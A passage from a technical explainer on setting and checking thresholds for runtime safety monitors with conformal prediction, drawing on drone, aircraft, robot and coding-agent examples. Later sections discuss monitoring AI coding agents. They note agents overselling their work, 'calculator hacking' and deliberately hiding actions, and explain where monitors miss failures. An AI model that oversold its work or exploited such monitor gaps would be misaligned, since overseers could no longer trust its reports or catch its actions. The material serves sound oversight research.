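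3. **Predicting.** A linear model, fitted only to the safe flights, uses the 18 numbers to predict the six measurements a quarter of a second later.
4. **Scoring.** The monitor uses the nearest-neighbour score from the earlier drone study, but compares predictions instead of current states. Low scores again indicate danger.
5. **Calibrating.** The program scores each of the 50 unsafe flights against the other 49 and sorts the results from lowest to highest. For a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 46th.

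Step 5 uses the same unsafe flights for the score and the threshold. Feldman and colleagues proved in their earlier work on drones that the bound still holds with this kind of score. A strictly fair comparison would also include the new flight among each old flight's possible neighbours. Leaving the new flight out can only raise an old flight's score, which raises the threshold and makes the monitor more cautious. By their theorem, the expected miss rate for 50 failures and a limit of 10% is between about 6% and 10%.

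Reusing the failures is especially helpful when there are few. In the drone study, the researchers had to hold back ten of their 25 failures to calibrate the random forest, which raised its lowest possible limit from 1/26 to 1/11.

During a flight, the pilot would see a single number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value. It is the smallest limit e at which the monitor would stay silent:

p-value = (number of calibration failures scoring at least as high + 1) / (N + 1)

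If two of the 50 calibration failures score at least as high as the current moment, the p-value is 3/51, or about 6%, which is below a limit of 10%, so the monitor does not alert the pilot. If 40 do, the p-value is 41/51, or about 80%, and the monitor alerts the pilot. The 80% means that the current score is well within the range that came before past violations. The pilot should not read it as an 80% chance of a violation, because harmless flights may sometimes produce such scores too.

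Feldman and colleagues built the flight monitor ten times, with new data each time, and tested each version on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below the limit. They also compared the monitor with four alternatives. The first skipped the prediction and applied the nearest-neighbour score directly to the 18 numbers. The second compressed those numbers to six with a standard statistical method that doesn't predict anything. The third used only the current sideways acceleration, and the fourth used its predicted value.

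The full monitor raised fewer false alarms than the first three, but the fourth did better still, probably because it used the definition of a violation directly. For a rudder doublet, an engineer should therefore prefer the simpler score. The nearest-neighbour score is useful when nobody can check the safety rule in flight, for example because checking it requires a slow calculation of airframe loads. Feldman and colleagues did not test such a rule. They also present the error rates only as curves, without stating a false-alarm rate for any particular limit.

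Feldman and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation, using the same fixed pilot inputs and linear equations throughout. The guarantee therefore holds only if the real aircraft is a draw from the simulated range and the pilot moves the rudder as in the simulations.

### What harmless runs are for

Harmless runs help developers design a score that separates safe runs from dangerous ones, as the safe flights did in the drone study. Developers also need harmless runs to measure the false-alarm rate, because the conformal bound does not limit it.

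Developers should measure the false alarm rate over whole runs, because the same rate per time step can produce very different rates per flight. A two-second rudder doublet has 40 time steps, and the monitor could raise a false alarm at any of them. If the chance were 1% per step and the steps were independent, about a third of harmless flights would set off an alarm. If every flight with a false alarm had one at all 40 steps, only 1% of harmless flights would.

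Some developers use harmless runs to set the threshold as well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that takes the highest risk score from each successful run and applies the ranking argument to those maximums. This limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run to allow for stages in which successful robots normally score higher. Its guarantee holds only approximately for tasks outside the calibration set.

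These methods are attractive because successful runs are easy to collect, but they put no limit on misses. A monitor with a false-alarm rate guaranteed to be below 5% could miss every failure. A developer with enough successful and failed runs can calculate one threshold that limits false alarms and another that limits misses, then compare them. If keeping misses within their limit requires alarms at scores that would produce too many false alarms, no threshold can meet both limits, and the developer needs a better score or a looser limit.

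### Different kinds of failure

A monitor can meet a limit on its overall miss rate and still miss nearly every failure of one kind. In the example with 50 failures, the threshold is set so that the monitor misses the four it rates least alarming. If those four are the only failures of a rare kind in the set, the monitor may miss that kind every time and still keep its overall miss rate below 10%.

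The fire detectors show a milder version of this problem. Sandireddy calibrated them on half of the images, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times with different divisions. With the overall limit set at 5%, the results were:

| What the image shows | Missed by first detector | Missed by second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Fire only | 4.6% | 1.9% |
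| Smoke only | 8.2% | 8.6% |

Both detectors met the overall limit because they detected smoke so reliably in the easier images. But faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the hardest images may matter most for early warning.

A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of failure and set stricter limits for more severe kinds, as the COVID-19 study did for its categories of patient. This takes more data, because each threshold is calibrated only on failures of its own kind. If 50 failures are divided equally among five kinds, each kind has only ten, and the lowest possible limit for any of them is 1/11, or 9%. During operation, the kind of failure that is developing is unknown. The monitor can apply all five thresholds and raise an alarm if the score crosses any of them, but this increases false alarms. If a kind of failure is missing from the calibration set,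 no bound can be calculated for it because it has no scores to rank.

### Successive moments of one run

The bound on missed runs holds even though the ranking argument covers only one moment of each failing run and the monitor checks every moment. In the drone study, Feldman and colleagues reason that a run with no alarm at all also had no alarm at the calibrated moment, so missed runs cannot be more common than misses at that moment. For the flight monitor, the calibrated moment is a quarter of a second before the violation, and an earlier alert also counts as a success.

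A monitor that misses a danger at one moment will probably miss it again a twentieth of a second later, because the measurements have barely changed. The bound doesn't make these misses independent, so a developer can't assume that a 10% miss rate means only a 1% chance of missing the danger twice in a row.

Misses can also cluster across vehicles, for example when a whole fleet meets the same unusual weather. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to the company that runs the fleet. They looked for such clustering and found that the miss rate varied little between random divisions of the driving data. With e at 6%, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether misses cluster in successive moments, because the researchers took only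 one trajectory from each scene to keep their examples exchangeable.

### Choosing the limit by cost

The best limit on misses depends on what each error costs. If p is the prevalence of harmful runs, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the expected cost per run is:

p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

A stricter limit is worthwhile if the misses it prevents would cost more than the false alarms it adds. Sandireddy's results for the first fire detector make it possible to work this out. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a fire. Out of 100,000 images, the detector would produce:

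| Limit on misses | Fires missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per additional fire caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 1,300 | – |
| 5% | 4.8 | 2,300 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 9,200 | 1,770 |

If one missed fire is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the 5% limit is the best of the three. Tightening it to 1% would make sense only if a miss were worse than about 1,770 false alarms. Going from 5% to 1% adds so many false alarms because some images of small, distant fires get scores close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch them also flags many harmless images.

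The right limit depends as much on how common failures are as on how harmful each kind of error is. If one image in 100 showed a fire, moving from 5% to 1% would add about 175 false alarms for each additional fire caught, instead of 1,770. A developer who weighs false alarms against missed failures using a calibration set in which half the runs are failures will therefore choose a limit that is much too strict for ordinary use.

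The same problem affects thresholds that maximise the F1 score, one of the two options in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026). F1 gives every miss and every false alarm the same weight, so the chosen threshold depends on how many of each occur in the calibration set. The paper's other option is a conformal threshold, for cases where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

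When a harm is hard to express as a cost, developers can set e as Feldman and colleagues did for their drone, by dividing the tolerable rate of harm without warning by the share of runs expected to become unsafe in operation. If one test flight in 50 becomes unsafe and at most one flight in 1,000 may become unsafe without warning, e is 0.001 / 0.02 = 5%, which requires at least 19 failures. If the tolerable rate is one in 10,000, e is 0.5% and the minimum is 199 failures.

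Whichever method they use, developers should fix e before they look at the calibration scores. Otherwise, they might notice that catching three of the failures causes most of the false alarms, and loosen the limit just enough to miss those three. The gap between those three scores and the rest may be due to chance, and the ranking argument does not hold for a limit chosen because of that gap. Developers can estimate the trade-off between misses and false alarms on other data, such as the runs they used for training, and keep the calibration failures for setting the final threshold.

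## Correcting for the difference between simulation and operation

A conformal threshold limits the miss rate only on failures from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on simulated failures whose scores follow a normal distribution, and sets the threshold to miss 10% of them. If real failures score half a standard deviation lower, the monitor misses about 22% of them, and if they score a full standard deviation lower, 39%.

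*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies a neural network that uses camera images to help one spacecraft approach another. The network locates 11 known points on the target, and a conformal threshold turns each estimated location into a disk that should contain the true point. Together, the disks define a set of possible positions and orientations. If no position and orientation fits all the disks, the set is empty, which serves as a warning. The dangerous case is a silent failure, where the set looks normal but excludes the true position and orientation.

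With a threshold calibrated on computer-generated images, up to 43.5% of the real test images led to silent failures. The network makes larger errors on real images, and if its confidence doesn't fall to match, the disks are too small.

### Adding a safety margin

The simplest remedy is to calibrate more strictly than necessary. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If p and q are the densities of the scores of real and simulated failures:

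d = ½ ∫ |p(s) − q(s)| ds

A miss is one such event, so the real miss rate is at most the simulated miss rate plus d. To keep it at or below e, the developer calibrates at e − d. For a 5% limit and a distance of 3%, that means calibrating at 2%, which takes at least 49 simulated failures instead of 19. The requirement rises steeply as d approaches the limit:

| Distance d | Calibrate at | Simulated failures needed |
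|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 2% | 3% | 33 |
| 3% | 2% | 49 |
| 4% | 1% | 99 |
| 5% or more | – | No number is enough |

Simulated failures are easy to produce, so the more serious drawback of tightening the limit is usually an increase in false alarms. For Sandireddy's first fire detector, tightening it from 5% to 1% to allow for a distance of 4% between simulation and operation would quadruple false alarms.

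The margin is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the whole difference between the distributions consists of extra misses. In the opening example, a shift of half a standard deviation gives d = 0.20, so the bound on the miss rate is 30%, although the actual rate is 22%.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use a more general family of distances called f-divergences. Let r be the real density at some point divided by the simulated density. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) over the simulated distribution, where f is a convex function that equals zero when r = 1. If the monitor catches a share β of simulated failures and the divergence is at most ε, the lowest possible share of real failures it catches is:

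g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε

Total variation uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|, which gives g(β) = β − ε, the subtraction above. Another common choice, the chi-squared divergence, uses f(r) = (r − 1)². If m is the simulated miss rate, the formula then becomes:

real miss rate ≤ m + √(ε m (1 − m))

With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 5%, the developer has to calibrate at about 1.35%, which requires 74 failures. Unlike total variation, the chi-squared divergence always leaves a usable threshold, because the allowance shrinks as m does. But using it requires a stronger assumption about the simulator, because the divergence is infinite if real failures can have scores that simulated failures never have.

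Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and puts it down. The monitor predicts how safely each run will end, and it should avoid overstating safety in at least 80% of runs. They calibrated it on runs where the box started within a 20-centimetre square, then tested it with the square moved 1 centimetre in each direction. Two versions of the monitor that also identify which part of the safety requirement is at risk exceeded the 80% target. In a simpler example involving an F-16's altitude, the monitor that predicted safety directly reached 80% only with the margin.

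The robot experiment also shows why developers should compare scores instead of whole runs. The two squares of starting positions have a total variation distance of about 0.10, but the estimated distances between the scores were only 0.051 and 0.076. Reducing a run to a score can lower an f-divergence but never raise it, so a simulator can be inaccurate in many details without affecting the threshold.

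The experiment took its "real" runs from the same simulator and used 800 of them to estimate the distance. The results support the mathematics, but they don't show that a developer could find the right margin for a real robot before deploying the robot.

### Reweighting the simulated runs

If the simulator is accurate but uses the wrong mix of conditions, a developer can correct the mix. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration example a weight equal to its conditions' share of operation divided by their share of the simulated runs. The developer then sets the threshold to catch enough of the total weight instead of enough examples. The total also includes the new run's weight, counted as a possible miss.

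Suppose it is foggy in 10% of simulated runs and 30% of real ones. Foggy runs have a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and clear runs have a weight of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. The simulator produced 50 failures, 20 of them in fog, including the four least alarming. For a miss rate limit of 10%, the ordinary method sets the threshold at the 46th most alarming score and misses those four. They carry 14% of the total weight, so the real miss rate would probably be too high. The weighted method sets the threshold at the 49th score when the new run is in fog, and at the 48th when it is clear.

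Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They built prediction intervals that should contain 90% of new measurements. When they changed the mix of test conditions, the intervals contained only 82.2%, and weighting raised this to 90.8%. They knew the correct weights because they had created the change themselves. A developer would have to estimate the weights, but could use weather records or logged requests rather than real failures, which makes the method attractive before release.

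Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for its effective size:

effective number of failures = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the fog example, the 50 failures count as about 35. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the largest weight is 21. Guarantees that scale with the largest weight are then as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

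Reweighting cannot help with conditions the simulator never produced. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the usual assumption that any condition possible in operation is also possible in the calibration data.

The method also assumes that the same conditions produce the same distribution of runs in the simulator and in reality. It could therefore correct for a change in what users ask a language model, but not for an inaccurate copy of the model's tools. The environment caused most of OpenAI's error in forecasting calculator hacking, so reweighting the conversations would have left most of that error uncorrected.

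Developers sometimes know more about the mix of failures than about the mix of conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift, where the categories change in frequency but examples within each category stay the same. If sensor faults caused half of the simulated failures but cause a tenth of real ones, each simulated sensor-fault failure would get a weight of 0.2.

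Chenni and colleagues corrected their simulated images instead of reweighting them. They trained image-translation networks on unlabelled real images, then used the networks to give the computer-generated images realistic surfaces and lighting. The translation did not move the spacecraft, so the original labels remained valid. Recalibrating on the translated images reduced silent failures to at most 3.3% of the real test images. It restored the intended coverage for error limits of 10% and above, which leaves doubt about the stricter limits that a safety monitor may need. The method also has no guarantee, because a translation network can make an image look realistic without reproducing the errors that real images cause.

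### Limiting the threshold with a few real failures

A developer with a few real failures can use them to restrict how far simulated ones move the threshold. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, do this by matching ranks:

1. For each rank among the real scores, they calculate where a score of that rank would probably fall among the synthetic scores if both came from the same distribution.
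2. They map a new score to the nearest synthetic score within that range.
3. They compare the mapped score with a conformal threshold calculated from the synthetic data.

In effect, the developer calculates the threshold from the synthetic scores and, if it isn't between two particular real scores, moves it to the nearer of the two. Bad synthetic data can therefore move the threshold only between those two real scores.

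One of their experiments used 15 real examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and an error limit of 5%. With the same settings, a monitor would use the simulated threshold unless it missed any of the 15 real failures, in which case the monitor would use the lowest score among those failures. The expected miss rate is at most 1/16, or 6.25%, however bad the simulator is. Ordinary calibration would need 19 real failures for a 5% limit.

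The worst case can be much further from the target. At a limit of 10%, the same settings allow a threshold that misses two of the 15 real failures, and the worst-case miss rate is 3/16, or almost 19%.

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on photographs from 30 categories. The goal was to give each photograph a list of possible labels that included the right one 95% of the time. With 15 real photographs, ordinary calibration produced lists too long to be useful. Calibration on generated images alone produced shorter lists, but for some categories they included the right label too rarely. The combined method stayed within its theoretical bounds and gave more informative lists than real photographs alone.

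A later version, which Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, works with many kinds of statistical test. For a monitor, it amounts to calculating three thresholds and using the middle one:

- the threshold from real failures at the intended limit, such as 5%
- the threshold from real failures at a slightly looser limit, such as 7%, called the guardrail
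- the threshold from real and simulated failures together, at the intended limit

The expected miss rate can't exceed the guardrail, and the monitor can't raise more false alarms than it would with the first threshold. The researchers suggest setting the guardrail a fifth to a half higher than the target, which is 6% to 7.5% for a 5% target.

In the experiments, generated images of Siberian huskies looked convincing, but a threshold based on them alone achieved only 60% coverage instead of 95%. The guardrail protects against this mistake. The generated images were more useful for magpies. With the looser limit and real photographs alone, coverage fell as low as 60% for some samples, while the combined method stayed close to 95% and varied much less.

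Another experiment used 10 real proteins and 1,000 synthetic ones to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to withhold as unreliable. For one protein, calibration on real data alone withheld the entire structure. The combined method withheld 85.6% of it, with an error of about 7%, above the 5% target but below the 10% guardrail.

These methods still need most of the real failures that ordinary calibration needs. Ordinary calibration at 5% needs 19, while a 6% guardrail needs 16 and a 7.5% guardrail needs 13. Their main benefit is a more stable threshold, because a single unusual failure moves it less.

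The researchers also suggest checking whether the error rates on real and synthetic data differ significantly, and ignoring the synthetic data if they do. This check is weak when there are few real failures. Suppose a threshold is expected to miss 5% of failures, and a developer rejects the simulator if the threshold misses three or more of 15 real ones. If the true miss rate were 10%, the developer would reject the simulator only 18% of the time.

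### Correcting an average with paired trials

Developers can also run the same cases in simulation and in reality, and use the differences to correct a simulated average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

estimated real average = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it to measure how well a robot arm picks up objects. They photographed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each. Each estimate combined 60 paired evaluations with additional simulation-only ones, up to 700 for one robot controller and more than 2,100 for another.

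The savings in real trials depended on how well the simulator predicted the result for each object. For a robot controller trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. Adding simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval for its average score from 0.187 to 0.160, so the same precision required over 25% fewer real trials. For a more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers limited that controller to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials.

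Adding simulated results makes the estimated miss rate more precise only if the differences between paired real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results are equally variable, the correlation between them has to be above 0.5. A monitor may not meet this condition, because misses often depend on small details. Suppose a monitor misses 8% of 2,000 simulated failures. The developer then stages 40 failures both in simulation and in operation. The monitor misses five in operation and three in simulation, including two that it misses in both. The corrected miss rate is 8% + 2/40 = 13%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 40 real failures alone would give 12.5% with almost the same margin.

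Matching every real trial to a simulated one can also be impractical. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairs by treating the test as a series of bets. For each candidate value μ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the real results will contradict it. If y is the next real result and λ is the stake, the new wealth is:

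old wealth × [1 + λ(y − μ)]

If μ is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. The developer can therefore rule out any value of μ for which the gambler's wealth reaches 20. A collection of simulators determines the stakes, and simulators that predict the real results well gain more influence. A bad simulator makes the confidence interval wider, but the interval remains valid. The developer can also check the results after every trial and stop at any time.

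For example, suppose the developer wants to rule out a miss rate of 20%, counting a miss as y = 1 and a catch as y = 0. With λ = −1, each caught failure multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so 17 catches in a row are enough to rule it out. With the largest possible stake, λ = −1.25, each catch multiplies the wealth by 1.25, so 14 are enough, but a single miss reduces the wealth to zero. Fourteen is also the minimum number of failures needed to establish a 20% limit with 95% confidence, so even a perfect simulator can't reduce it further.

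In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. Both this method and paired trials estimate an average, so they can measure the miss rate at a given threshold but don't determine which threshold to use. Estimating a miss rate also requires real failures.

### Estimating the gap

The safety margin requires a value for d. With unpaired runs, the developer can estimate the distribution of scores in each setting and compare the two distributions. Zhao and colleagues did this by replacing each score with a small bell curve, adding the curves within each setting, and measuring the area between the two totals. With few real runs, chance differences make this estimate of d unreliable, and it can be well above zero even if the true distributions are identical.

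A developer can set a different kind of margin by running the same situations in simulation and in real operation. Suppose the developer does this for 50 dangerous situations, and the real score is never more than 0.1 less alarming than the simulated one. By the ranking argument, a new pair has at most a 1 in 51 chance of a larger drop. If the developer makes the threshold 0.1 more cautious, the real miss rate is at most about 2 percentage points above the simulated miss rate at the original threshold.

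The gap between simulation and operation may be small in some situations and large in others. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) describes a way to estimate how a simulator's error varies across scenarios, using a limited batch of real results from each. A developer could use this estimate to check whether a simulator with a small average error is still badly wrong in a few scenarios. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes bounds, with a stated confidence level, on the difference between simulated and real motion for each system state and control input.

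### When real failures are missing

Estimating d for rare failures requires data that the developer lacks. The developer could compare the two cumulative distributions instead of the full densities, because a miss depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Even then, by a standard inequality, the developer would need about 1,660 real failures to estimate the largest difference to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 50 real failures, the uncertainty is about 17 points. Testing the threshold directly takes far fewer failures, since catching 59 out of 59 is enough to show that the miss rate is at most 5%. A developer with enough real failures to measure d therefore doesn't need the margin.

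One reply is that near misses can stand in for failures. A test pilot can repeat manoeuvres that reach 0.45 g, just below the forbidden 0.5 g, and engineers can compare the monitor's scores in flight and in simulation. This is reasonable if the same physics applies on both sides of the limit, but much less convincing if the failure involves something new, such as a stall that changes the airflow over the wing. Similarly, a coding agent's harmless mistakes with temporary files may reveal little about how the monitor scores a deliberate attempt to hide an action.

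Another way to correct for the difference is to measure the errors in the simulator's physics during normal operation and calculate how they would affect a dangerous run. Data from normal operation is plentiful, but any error bound for untested states depends on an assumption about how quickly the error can grow between tested states.

A developer can also ask how large a gap the monitor could tolerate. Zhao and colleagues note that, in practice, the designer can choose the size of the gap. With 500 simulated failures and a threshold at the least alarming one, the expected simulated miss rate is 0.2%, so a 5% limit holds for any gap d up to 4.8%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 4.8% covers a shift of only about an eighth of a standard deviation. But if engineers have good evidence that the simulator shifts every score by the same amount, the same threshold can tolerate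 a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations.

Knowing how the simulator goes wrong can be more useful than thousands of extra runs. This knowledge makes a threshold set in simulation more credible, and it is enough for deciding whether to begin supervised operation. But every claim about the real miss rate still depends on an assumption about how simulation differs from operation, and the developer can't test that assumption on failures without data from real ones.

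### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends mainly on the number of real failures available. For a miss limit of 5%, a developer could use the following guide:

| Real failures | How to set the threshold | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use simulated failures, reweight them to match real conditions, and add a margin | A miss rate of at most 5% if the assumed gap is large enough |
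| 1 to 12 | Do the same, and keep the real failures for testing | If the monitor catches 10 out of 10, a miss rate of at most 26% with 95% confidence |
| 13 to 18 | Combine real and simulated failures, with a guardrail | An average miss rate of at most 7.5%, or 6% with 16 or more failures |
| 19 to 58 | Use real failures alone, or add simulated ones with a guardrail if the threshold is unstable | An average miss rate of at most 5%, or the guardrail's limit |
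| 59 or more | Use real failures alone | A miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence |

From the third row on, the developer uses the real failures to set the threshold, so can't also use them to test it. The claims in those rows hold only if future failures come from the same distribution as the ones collected. A developer with ten failures from one airport should find out whether failures elsewhere look similar before trying to collect nineteen.

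Paired trials and betting are most useful when the developer has already chosen a threshold, each real test is expensive, and the simulator predicts individual results well. If it predicts them badly, the developer should spend the remaining budget on staging more real failures.

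## Checking the calibration in use and knowing when to redo it

Once a system is in use, its developers can check whether the monitor performs as they predicted. They should write the predictions down before release, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, because otherwise they could explain away almost any number of alarms afterwards.

### Comparing alarms with predictions

Suppose a coding agent handles 100,000 sessions in its first month. The developer expects one session in 1,000 to be harmful, with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Reviewers then check the alarms and find only 45 true ones, half as many as expected. Two explanations fit:

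| | Prediction | If harm is rarer | If the monitor is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Misses | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| False alarms | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| All alarms | 590 | 545 | 545 |

The alarms are identical in the last two columns, so reviewing more of them won't help.

Comparing a monitor's alerts with incidents reported by other sources can reveal some of its misses. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation set off the most severe alert. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. For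 example, if employees had reported 20 incidents and the monitor had caught them all, that would rule out a miss rate above about 14%, but only for harms that employees notice.

### Reviewing runs without alarms

To find the remaining misses, developers have to review a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. If p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of these runs that are misses is:

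q = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A 95% chance of finding at least one miss takes about 3/q reviews, and a 95% chance of finding at least three takes about 6.3/q. Prevalence makes an enormous difference. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports severe overselling by the agent in 1.8% of a collection of real coding sessions. The table compares that rate with a harm that occurs in 0.1% of sessions, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.5%:

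| Prevalence | Miss rate | Misses among runs without alarms | Reviews to find one | Reviews to find three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 30% | 1 in 180 | 550 | 1,150 |
| 1.8% | 10% | 1 in 540 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 9,900 | 20,900 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 29,800 | 62,600 |

Even three misses give only a rough estimate, since a count of three is compatible with an average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, but that may be enough to choose between two explanations. In the first example, reviewing 5,400 sessions without alarms would turn up about three misses if the monitor is worse than predicted, and most likely none if harm is rarer.

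Developers can review fewer sessions by concentrating on those that scored just below the alarm threshold, but they should still sample the rest. Suppose they review 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions without alarms, and 1,000 of the other 94,000. They find two misses in the first group and none in the second. Since they reviewed one in five sessions in the first group, they estimate that it contains ten misses. The second group could still contain up to about 280, including any harmful sessions that the monitor confidently rated as safe.

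Reviewers also overlook harm. Developers can measure how often by adding a few sessions with known harm to the review queue, without telling the reviewers which ones or showing them the monitor's scores.

If failures come in one at a time, developers can use the betting method from the previous section as a running test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) applies it to a system that retrieves documents for a language model. With a permitted miss rate of 10% and a stake of 2, each miss multiplies the imaginary gambler's wealth by 2.8, and each catch multiplies it by 0.8. Four misses among the first nine failures raise the wealth from 1 to just over 20. If the failures are independent, that is good evidence that the miss rate exceeds 10%, and the developer should recalibrate.

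The version for late results requires that the delay not depend on whether the monitor caught the failure. This condition tends not to hold for monitors, because a caught failure is known as soon as the alarm goes off, while a missed one may not be discovered until a complaint arrives weeks later. A developer could wait a fixed time, such as two months, before counting any of the failures from a given week.

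### When the system changes

Further training can make a system safer but its monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022) with a neural network that learned to drive in CARLA, an open-source city simulator. They saved five versions of the network during training and paired each with the same monitor, which used no machine learning. The monitor tracked obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the emergency brakes.

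Each version drove through the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every crash with the emergency brakes enabled for the last two seconds. These are the results for the second and fifth versions with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road:

| Crashes per 1,000 km | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
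| Without the monitor | 690 | 510 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 517 | 306 |
| Not prevented | 173 | 204 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 40% |

On its own, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The extra training had removed about 210 crashes that the monitor could prevent and added about 30 that it couldn't.

The rate of harm that remains is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the miss rate. With 26% fewer dangerous situations, the miss rate could have risen from 25% to 34% before the car as a whole became less safe. A developer who assumed that the miss rate hadn't changed would have predicted 107 crashes per 1,000 km for the fifth version, averaged over all four levels of traffic, when the actual figure was 174. The false-alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth versions in the two conditions with extra vehicles.

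Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect exists, but don't claim it is common. Their car was far more dangerous than any real one, and all five versions came from a single training run. In lighter traffic, the second and fifth versions were about equally safe with the monitor. The study is still a strong argument against assuming that a monitor's miss rate on one version will hold for the next. A new coding agent might similarly stop making the clumsy mistakes its monitor recognises but keep making subtle ones.

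### When alarms change the runs

When a monitor prevents a violation, the records don't show that the violation would have happened. Suppose 100 test flights would have broken the safety limit, and the monitor prompts the pilot to abort 90 of them in time. The records contain only the other ten violations, all without a timely alarm, so counting recorded violations gives a miss rate of 100% instead of 10%. Developers can correct this by replaying the aborted flights without the monitor, as Waymo does with takeovers.

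Alarms can also invalidate the calibration set. A set recorded with no monitor running contains no runs in which an aircraft braked after an alarm or an agent reacted to a blocked command.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem for a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead. The controller also always keeps a fallback plan that doesn't need the camera, which is to brake to a stop. The monitor receives an anomaly score that rises when the images look unfamiliar. It has to raise an alarm no later than the first fault, defined as the camera network's estimate being wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

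Sinha and colleagues take one score from each calibration run that has a fault, the score at the moment of the first fault, and apply the ranking argument to those scores. They don't need later scores because the aircraft should already be braking by then. While they collect the runs, a supervisor program that knows the aircraft's true position triggers the brakes at exactly the moment of the first fault, so the calibration runs use the same controller and fallback as the runs in operation.

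If N calibration runs contain a fault and δ is the limit the developer chooses, the miss rate is at most:

δ + 1/(N + 1) + d

Here, d is the total variation distance between the observations at the first fault in calibration and in operation. With 50 faults, a limit of 5% and d = 0, the bound is about 7%. The researchers prove that d is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the developer collects the data with the same controller and a perfect supervisor. For the aircraft to be safe, the fallback must also work and the sensors it relies on must stay accurate.

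Sinha and colleagues trained the camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then calibrated the monitor on 100 runs with varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have left it.

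The calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so these results support the method under the conditions its proof requires. On a real runway, the supervisor would need an accurate position from another source and would have to react instantly. The method also doesn't let the aircraft return to normal operation after an alarm. A coding agent usually continues after a block, so its developers would need calibration sessions that include blocked commands and what the agent did next.

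### When the environment drifts

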